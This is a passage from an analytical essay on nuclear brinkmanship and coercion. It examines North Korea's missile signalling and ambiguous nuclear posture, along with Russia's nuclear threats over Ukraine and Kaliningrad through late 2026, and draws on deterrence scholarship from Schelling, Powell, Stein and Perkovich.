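On October 31, 2022, seven weeks after North Korea passed its nuclear law, the United States and South Korea began Vigilant Storm, an exercise with about 240 aircraft. Pak Jong Chon, a senior North Korean official, warned the two countries of "the most horrible price in history" if they attacked. On November 2 North Korea fired more than 20 missiles, the most it had fired in a single day. One crossed the disputed sea boundary and landed 57 kilometers from the South Korean city of Sokcho. Residents of a nearby island went to shelters, and South Korean jets fired three missiles into the sea north of the boundary.

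The next day North Korea launched an intercontinental missile, which apparently failed in flight. Japan's government warned the public that the missile had passed over the country, then withdrew the statement. The allies extended the exercise by a day and added two B-1B bombers. North Korea flew large numbers of warplanes and fired more missiles.

North Korea gave up more control with this barrage than it had with the Guam plan. A faulty missile could have hit a ship or a town while both air forces were active, and South Korea would have had to decide how hard to hit back. Still, none of the missiles carried a nuclear warhead, so any nuclear war would have had to grow out of a conventional clash. South Korea plainly noticed the danger, but neither ally gave way, so the barrage failed if it was meant to loosen the alliance. The allies had already responded to the September law by reaffirming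 their aim of denuclearization and promising more visits by American strategic forces. In April 2023 they set up a joint group for nuclear planning.

North Korea continued to send such signals in 2026. In September it warned that allied cooperation against weapons of mass destruction could bring a nuclear response (Reddy 2026, *North Korea warns US-ROK WMD cooperation could trigger nuclear response*). On October 3 it tested an intermediate-range missile, which South Korea's military interpreted as a protest against a South Korean hypersonic test. It tested more ballistic missiles on October 12 and put the amended constitution online in November (Cole 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*).

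A landmine may have created more uncontrolled risk than any of these. On September 21 a mine exploded in the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas and wounded three South Korean soldiers. Investigators concluded that the mine was North Korean, but North Korea denied responsibility. Incidents like this can start a clash that neither government planned, although the clash would have to escalate much further to become a nuclear war.

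South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has taken down propaganda loudspeakers and withdrawn some troops from guard posts. These steps are poor evidence that coercion worked, because Lee wanted better relations anyway and Kim has rejected his approaches. Kim wants Washington to respect North Korea's "constitutional status" and end what he calls hostile policy, according to ISW's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026*. That status includes its nuclear weapons.

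### Ambiguity about a deliberate choice

North Korea has also kept its enemies unsure how Kim would deliberately use nuclear weapons. Cho and Petrovics (2022), in *North Korea's Strategically Ambiguous Nuclear Posture*, contrast countries such as Pakistan, which plan to use nuclear weapons first against a stronger army, with India and China, which plan mainly to retaliate. North Korea's threats of preemption, vulnerable arsenal and weaker conventional forces suggested first use, but Kim's tight control over the arsenal, some of his other statements and the lack of proven battlefield nuclear weapons suggested retaliation.

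Kim Jong Un's wording in 2016 added to the doubt about when North Korea would use nuclear weapons. He promised not to use them first unless hostile forces violated the country's sovereignty "with nukes". In the official English version, the phrase seems to refer to enemies that possess nuclear weapons, which would allow a nuclear reply to a conventional attack. Cho and Petrovics think the Korean version refers to an attack made with nuclear weapons, so a conventional attack would not release him from the promise.

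They argue that North Korea may deter better by mixing a first-use posture with a retaliatory one than by choosing either. An open plan for first use could provoke the United States into striking early, while a promise only to retaliate would be hard to believe because North Korea's weapons might not survive an attack. They distinguish this mixed posture from brinkmanship because it depends on doubt about whether North Korea would launch deliberately, rather than on the risk of an inadvertent launch.

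That distinction is right, but ambiguity can also leave something to chance. If Kim moved missiles out of storage to protect them, an enemy unsure of his plans might think he was about to fire. Cho and Petrovics acknowledge this danger and say the ambiguity may be unintentional. The ambiguity has narrowed since their article appeared in July 2022. The law North Korea passed two months later explicitly allows first use, and Han describes drills simulating tactical nuclear strikes on South Korean ports, airbases and command posts.

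### How much leverage does a small arsenal give?

In a 2003 study of brinkmanship, Powell considered what would happen if small hostile states acquired nuclear weapons. Their leverage depends on what is at stake. On the scale used earlier, where disaster is a loss of 1,000, suppose Kim would lose 800 if his regime fell and Washington would lose 10 by giving up an attempt to overthrow him. Kim would then accept up to an 80 percent risk of disaster and Washington only 1 percent, so even a small nuclear danger could protect him. The balance reverses if he demands that American troops leave South Korea. If he would lose 10 by dropping that demand and Washington would lose 50 by accepting it, Washington can tolerate five times as much risk as he can.

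Missile defense raises the maximum risk of disaster that the United States would accept. If the expected loss from a disaster were 1,000, Washington would accept a risk of up to 1 percent to avoid losing 10. If missile defense halved that loss to 500, Washington would accept up to 2 percent, because the expected loss at the limit would still be 10. Powell concluded that such a defense would give the United States more freedom of action but could also make a nuclear launch more likely.

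Matthew Kroenig applied similar reasoning to nuclear superiority. He argued that a state with more weapons can expect to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it should be willing to run more risk. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), he examined 52 crisis dyads, or pairs of opposing nuclear states, counting each confrontation once from each side. The state with more weapons achieved its aims a little over half the time, and the state with fewer about one time in six. If the pattern holds, North Korea would be at a disadvantage in a crisis with the United States, because its arsenal is a small fraction of the American one.

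Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a different result in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013). They studied more than 200 threats from 1918 to 2001 that demanded a change in another state's behavior. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. In their view, nuclear weapons are little use for seizing disputed territory, and using them for any lesser goal would have serious consequences for the state that did so, so threats to use them for such purposes are hard to believe.

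Kroenig counted a state as successful if it achieved its basic goals in a crisis, which could mean just defending what it had, while Sechser and Fuhrmann counted only compliance with demands. Both datasets end in 2001, five years before North Korea's first nuclear test. The two studies still give little reason to expect that Kim could extract major concessions, though neither rules out that he could deter an invasion.

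### Brinkmanship or a race to strike first?

In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald sort crises by whether states have strong reasons to use nuclear weapons first and whether leaders can control escalation. In a brinkmanship crisis, states have little reason to use nuclear weapons first, but leaders may lose control of events. In a firestorm crisis, states have strong reasons to go first and leaders have poor control. In a staircase crisis, states also have strong reasons to go first, but leaders keep control and may escalate deliberately. When leaders have good control and no state gains by going first, the crisis is stable at the nuclear level, and states may feel freer to fight below that level.

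A Korean crisis could escalate quickly and uncontrollably if Kim thought an attack on him was coming. Suppose he would lose 1,000 units if he waited and was attacked, nothing if he waited and no attack came, and 900 if he struck first. He would do better to strike first only if he put the chance of an attack above 90 percent. If striking first could limit his losses to 600, the threshold would fall to 60 percent. American retaliation would probably destroy his regime in either case, which keeps the threshold high, but a false alarm could frighten him into believing within minutes that the chance of an attack exceeded it. Schelling's strategy of gradually raising a shared risk of war would then be of little use, because neither side would have time to back down.

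A larger and better hidden arsenal gives Kim less reason to strike first. Delegating launch authority would reduce that pressure further, since killing him would no longer disarm the country, but it would also give more people the chance to make a mistake. These changes could make a Korean crisis less a race to strike first and more a contest of brinkmanship. Whether they do also depends on South Korea and the United States, which would have a stronger reason to attack early if North Korean officers could fire nuclear weapons on their own authority.

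## Were Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine brinkmanship, and did they work?

Russia did not share North Korea's reason for threatening early use, because its arsenal is too large for an enemy to destroy in a first strike. It made nuclear threats mainly to keep other countries out of a war it had started. When President Vladimir Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022, he warned that any country that interfered would face consequences "such as you have never seen in your entire history". He did not explain what would count as interference.

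Putin then ordered Russia's deterrence forces into a "special regime of combat duty", a phrase that matched no term in published Russian doctrine. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (Janice Gross Stein, 2023) dates this order to the day before the invasion, but the Russian state news agency TASS reported it on February 27, and *Putin Orders Russian Nuclear Weapons on Higher Alert* (Bugos, 2022) gives the same date. The date matters because Western governments had begun to respond by then, and Putin cited their "aggressive statements" and economic measures as his reasons.

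The order turned out to mean extra staff. On February 28 Defense Minister Sergei Shoigu reported that more people were on duty at the command posts of the missile forces, two fleets and the long-range bombers, according to Mazurenko (2022), in *Nuclear weapons*. The United States gave no sign that it would raise its own alert level, but France responded in March by quietly putting three of its four nuclear-armed submarines to sea, where it normally keeps one. It expected Russia to notice.

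### The autumn of 2022

In September 2022 Ukrainian forces broke through near Kharkiv and were pushing toward Kherson. On September 21 Putin said Russia would use "all weapon systems available to us" if anyone threatened its territorial integrity, and added, "This is not a bluff." Nine days later he declared four Ukrainian regions, including Kherson, to be part of Russia, so by Moscow's account Ukraine was now advancing into Russian territory.

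American intelligence agencies told President Biden that there was up to a 50 percent chance of Russia using nuclear weapons if its lines collapsed and its hold on Crimea was in doubt. *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (Perkovich 2026) takes this figure from Bob Woodward's book *War*. People often quote the figure without the condition. If the chance of such a collapse had been one in five, the overall risk of nuclear use from it would have been at most 10 percent.

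The agencies had also overheard senior Russian commanders discussing when and how they might use a tactical nuclear weapon, though Putin reportedly took no part. In October Shoigu accused Ukraine of preparing a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Many Western observers suspected that Russia was inventing a pretext, but Stein cites limited evidence that Russian generals believed the charge. International inspectors found no such bomb in Ukraine.

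The top American general, Mark Milley, called his Russian counterpart, Valery Gerasimov, and they discussed when Russian doctrine allowed nuclear use. American officials also signaled that they would answer a tactical nuclear strike with a severe conventional attack. On October 27 Putin said Russia saw no need to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Two weeks later Russian troops abandoned the city of Kherson, which Putin had just annexed, and no nuclear strike followed.

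### Belarus and the doctrine of 2024

In 2023 Russia began moving tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus, whose government had offered to host them. The move put some weapons closer to NATO, but they remained under Russian control, so Belarusian officers did not gain the power to start a nuclear war.

Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only when "the very existence of the state is in jeopardy". In November 2024, days after Washington allowed Ukraine to fire long-range American missiles into Russia, Putin approved broader terms. The Ukrainian site Vlasti.net, citing the Institute for the Study of War, reports that Russia may now use nuclear weapons if a conventional attack threatens its territorial integrity or that of Belarus. It may also use them if it learns that large numbers of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones are crossing its border. Two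 days after the change, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile can carry nuclear warheads but carried none that day.

The new terms reversed a trend toward narrower conditions for nuclear use. In the early 2000s, when its army was weak, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons in any situation "critical to the national security", and it narrowed that language as its conventional forces improved. Stein warned in 2023 that the army's poor performance in Ukraine might lower the threshold again. The wording did loosen, but Ukraine kept sending drones and missiles into Russia without provoking a nuclear response. A looser doctrine permits Putin to use nuclear weapons in more situations, but it becomes a less reliable guide to what he will do each time he chooses not to use them.

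### One serious threat or 135?

Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, counted 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between the invasion and mid-December 2024. Perkovich, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks only one of them deserved the name. He sorts alarming signals into four types:

- An allusion is a reference to nuclear weapons and the damage they could do, without a specific or imminent threat to use them.
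- An expressed threat is an official statement, backed by gestures or preparations, that nuclear use may be imminent unless the adversary does or stops doing something.
- A gesture is a visible action involving nuclear forces that the state wants others to detect.
- A preparation is a step toward actually using the weapons, such as mounting warheads on missiles and moving them to launch points.

Perkovich himself classified the exercise, the February 27 order and the autumn 2022 threat in the table below. The other rows apply his definitions.

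| Date | Signal | Closest type |
|---|---|---|
| February 19, 2022 | Heavily filmed exercise of strategic forces | Gesture |
| February 24, 2022 | Warning of unprecedented consequences | Allusion |
| February 27, 2022 | "Special regime of combat duty" | Allusion with a gesture |
| September–October 2022 | "This is not a bluff", with secret signs of activity | Expressed threat, possibly with preparations |
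| From 2023 | Tactical weapons moved to Belarus | Gesture |
| November 2024 | Broader nuclear doctrine | Allusion |
| September 2026 | Warning to NATO not to isolate Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave on the Baltic | Allusion, but with a stated condition |

Perkovich judges how serious a statement is by asking whether it came from the leader who can order a launch, whether it made a clear demand, whether the state's losses met its own criteria for nuclear use, and whether the state had to act at once. Most of the 135 statements fail several of these tests. In nearly every case, officials in Washington, London, Paris and NATO said they had seen no preparations for nuclear use. In late September 2022, by contrast, Putin himself spoke while his army was losing ground, and US officials had intelligence that alarmed them.

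Nobody has published that intelligence, which weakens the case for taking the episode seriously. Perkovich has heard only vague hints that the intelligence included activity around shorter-range nuclear weapons. Stein wrote in 2023 that Russia had not taken such weapons out of storage for use. The two accounts are compatible if the activity did not involve moving warheads, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

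Perkovich deliberately leaves out accidental nuclear use. His method can show that a leader was probably not about to order a strike, but a low score is weak evidence about whether events might have escaped the leader's control. He also treats secrecy as a sign of danger, since a state planning a real attack would hide it, but a state practicing brinkmanship needs its adversary to see the danger. If Russia was making secret preparations in 2022, they put pressure on Washington only because American intelligence found them.

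### How much control did Putin give up?

Stein concludes that Russia only "weakly" approximated the threat that leaves something to chance, because Putin did not give up any control. In her view, he used vague language about an alert as a substitute.

*Russia's Nuclear Signalling Problem* (2026), an article from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that a contradictory or noncommittal threat can coerce because its vagueness prevents anyone from ruling out nuclear use, even if nobody thinks it likely. The article's main example is the February 27 order. Officials with access to intelligence could see that little had changed, but the public could not, and governments under pressure from frightened voters tended to be cautious. Russian officials also wanted to impress their own public, which made it harder for foreigners to tell which statements were meant for them.

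This is a looser idea than Schelling's, because a government can be vague about a decision it fully controls, as NATO was under flexible response. But Schelling did count one kind of unpredictability that can arise with the chain of command intact. In a passage Stein quotes, he wrote that "we may surprise him for the same reason that we may surprise ourselves". Stein thinks Putin may not have known what he would do if he faced defeat. If so, whether he would use nuclear weapons in the autumn of 2022 depended partly on chance even with him in full command, as Pauly and McDermott's account of leaders under stress would predict. There is no evidence that he created this uncertainty on purpose.

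Russian forces created more tangible risks through actions that did not involve nuclear weapons. ICDS points to Russian pilots who flew dangerously close to NATO aircraft and to the fighting around Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. A mid-air collision could have led to a clash that neither side had chosen, which is close to Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance. The most direct danger from the fighting at the plant, however, was a release of radiation.

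### What Western governments believed and did

Western leaders saw a danger of nuclear war. Biden spoke of avoiding a third world war, and his officials ran an exercise on how to respond to a Russian tactical nuclear strike. In April 2022 the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, cited the risk of nuclear war when he refused to send tanks. France's submarine deployment is stronger evidence than any speech, because it changed the readiness of a nuclear force. It is harder to show that Russia's signals caused the fear, since any war against a country with thousands of nuclear weapons would have been frightening.

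Biden set his main limits early, several of them before Putin's warnings. He did not want a war between NATO and Russia, and he would not send troops or attack Russian forces unless Russia attacked the United States or its allies. He would not try to remove Putin or help Ukraine strike beyond its borders. He also warned that any nuclear use would have severe consequences. When Ukraine asked NATO to close its airspace to Russian aircraft, he refused because American and Russian pilots might have shot at each other.

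Within those limits, Washington followed a policy Stein calls "learning by doing". It sent a new kind of weapon, waited to see how Russia reacted, and moved on to the next if Russia did no more than protest. It began with shoulder-fired missiles. After Russia began heavy attacks on civilian infrastructure, the United States supplied HIMARS mobile rocket launchers with limited-range rockets. Armored vehicles and Patriot air defenses followed. In January 2023, nine months after Scholz's refusal, the United States, Britain and Germany agreed to send tanks. That May, Britain sent Storm Shadow missiles, which could reach Crimea, and Biden approved training Ukrainian pilots on F-16 fighters.

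Washington also loosened its limits over time. It continued to ask Ukraine not to hit Russia with American weapons, but officials said privately that they did not object to strikes with Ukraine's own. By late 2024, Washington had dropped much of the restriction on American weapons.

Stein infers that Russian threats slowed American aid and narrowed its scope without stopping it. She bases this partly on conversations with officials, and admits that nobody can know what Washington would have sent otherwise. Some of the delay would have happened anyway, because arms factories were short of stock and Ukrainian crews needed training. Washington's refusal to send missiles that could reach far into Russia is better evidence of the threats' effect, because shortages do not explain it.

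If Russia wanted to keep NATO troops out of Ukraine, it succeeded, although Biden had ruled out sending troops before the invasion. He may have been responding more to Russia's nuclear arsenal than to anything Putin said about it. If the threats were meant to end Western aid or sanctions, they failed, and the most serious one did not stop Ukraine from retaking Kherson.

ICDS describes ambiguity as a "wasting asset". Russian warnings influenced Western debates in 2022, but by 2024 governments had heard many of them and seen none carried out. Allies that had disagreed about Russia's limits came to similar estimates, and the public got used to the warnings. Russia could have renewed the fear by visibly moving nuclear weapons toward use, but it did not. This explanation fits the timing of Western decisions well, but so does the simpler one that Ukraine's needs grew as the war went on and governments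 became willing to take larger risks to meet them.

### Bluff, restraint or luck?

Some critics think the West should have treated Putin's nuclear threats as a bluff much sooner. Andriy Yermak, then the head of Ukraine's presidential office, urged governments to reject Russian nuclear blackmail in September 2022, at the height of the scare. Critics argue that Putin never meant to order a nuclear strike, because he would have lost the support of China, India and Brazil and endangered his rule at home. On this view, Western governments were frightened mainly by their own speculation, and Ukraine lost opportunities on the battlefield as a result.

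Stein replies that these critics claim to know Putin's intentions, though almost nobody has access to him. They also assume that the only danger was a deliberate order, but since Putin kept control, they are at least right to ask what he intended.

A different explanation is that both sides held back, and each made it easier for the other to do so. NATO kept its troops out of the fighting, and Russia did not attack supply convoys on the territory of NATO members. Stein finds it plausible that Western restraint helped deter Russia by assuring its leaders that NATO would not join the war unless they attacked it first. If so, the absence of escalation would not show that the restraint was unnecessary. But Russia also had a strong military reason to leave the convoys alone, since its forces were weaker than NATO's. No Russian records are available to show which reason mattered more.

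Those who argue that Russia was bluffing rely heavily on the fact that the West crossed one Russian red line after another without nuclear retaliation. This does not prove that the threats carried no risk, because, in Schelling's comparison, a player can survive a turn at Russian roulette even when the gun is loaded.

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that each crossed line carries a 5 percent risk of nuclear escalation and that it carries none. Ten lines are then crossed without nuclear escalation. That outcome was certain if there was no risk, and about 60 percent likely if the risk was 5 percent each time. The probability that the risk is real therefore falls from 50 percent to 0.6/(0.6 + 1), or about 37 percent. If the suspected risk had been 20 percent per crossing, the same outcome would have been only 11 percent likely, and the probability that the risk is real would have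 fallen to about 10 percent.

Ten crossings without incident are therefore good evidence against a large risk, but they do little to rule out a small one. In both versions of the example, the observer should still put the risk of the eleventh crossing at nearly 2 percent. A government that accepts at most a 1 percent risk should stop at ten, while one that accepts up to 5 percent can go on.

The calculation also assumes that every crossing is equally dangerous, which favors the critics. Sending tanks while the front is stable reveals little about what Russia would do if its army were collapsing in Crimea. Stein worries that governments may infer too much from their own success. She quotes Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, who warned that a country advancing in small steps will probably not know when it has crossed the real line.

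### The Baltic in late 2026

In September 2026 Russia sent NATO a diplomatic note about Kaliningrad, which lies between Poland and Lithuania. Bayer and Trevelyan (2026), in the Reuters report *Russia sends nuclear warning to NATO as tensions rise in the Baltic*, quote Russia as ready to use its entire arsenal, "including nuclear weapons", if NATO countries tried to isolate the region. The Russian magazine Profil reported that the note contained no direct nuclear threat, which is hard to reconcile with that wording. NATO replied that it was a defensive alliance and that nuclear threats were unhelpful.

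This threat is easier to believe than the earlier ones because Kaliningrad is Russian territory, and Russia would lose more by giving it up than by tolerating tanks in Ukraine. NATO could also comply more easily, since it would only have to refrain from a blockade. If NATO doesn't impose one, that will be poor evidence that the warning worked, since it may never have intended to.

Putin repeated the warning on October 1, saying that an attack on Kaliningrad would "inevitably and immediately" raise the question of using every weapon Russia had, according to Chronicle.lu's *Putin Says World Faces Dangerous Moment, Warns West Against Escalation* (2026). In the same speech he described escalation almost as Schelling had, as a process that might quickly, and unexpectedly for everyone, reach a point where nothing can be changed. But describing that process does not bring anyone closer to that point,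 and his warning about Kaliningrad concerned a decision he would make himself.

On November 19, Putin, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They did not mention Ukraine or announce arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). But four days later Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that Ukraine and NATO had created situations in which Russia could consider a nuclear strike. He conceded that Russia had not yet seen a direct need for one. Sanders (2026), in *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*, notes that Medvedev has little direct power. The Institute for the Study of War interpreted his article as an attempt to make Western governments restrain Ukraine's attacks on Russian territory.

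Trump's envoy Jared Kushner then said that Putin had "agreed not to use nuclear weapons", according to Meduza's *Jared Kushner says Putin has shown 'restraint' in Ukraine* (2026). If Putin made that promise, he was lowering the perceived risk of a deliberate strike, which is the reverse of brinkmanship. He may still gain from it, because a government that has frightened others can get credit for reassuring them.

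A promise of that kind does not prevent accidents. On November 21 a Ukrainian drone hit the Russian cargo ship Sparta II in the Gulf of Finland, and the damaged vessel drifted into the waters of Finland, a NATO member. Lemon (2026), in *Russian Diplomat Warns Nuclear War 'Inching Closer' With NATO*, reports that a Russian envoy, Dmitry Polyansky, accused NATO countries of taking part in such attacks and of rehearsing the seizure of Kaliningrad. Schelling listed taking on a headstrong ally as one way to raise a shared risk. Ukraine is a NATO partner, not a member, and can attack Russian ships near NATO's coasts whether or not Washington wants it to. A Russian captain who mistook a Finnish patrol boat for part of such an attack could start a clash that neither Putin nor NATO had chosen.
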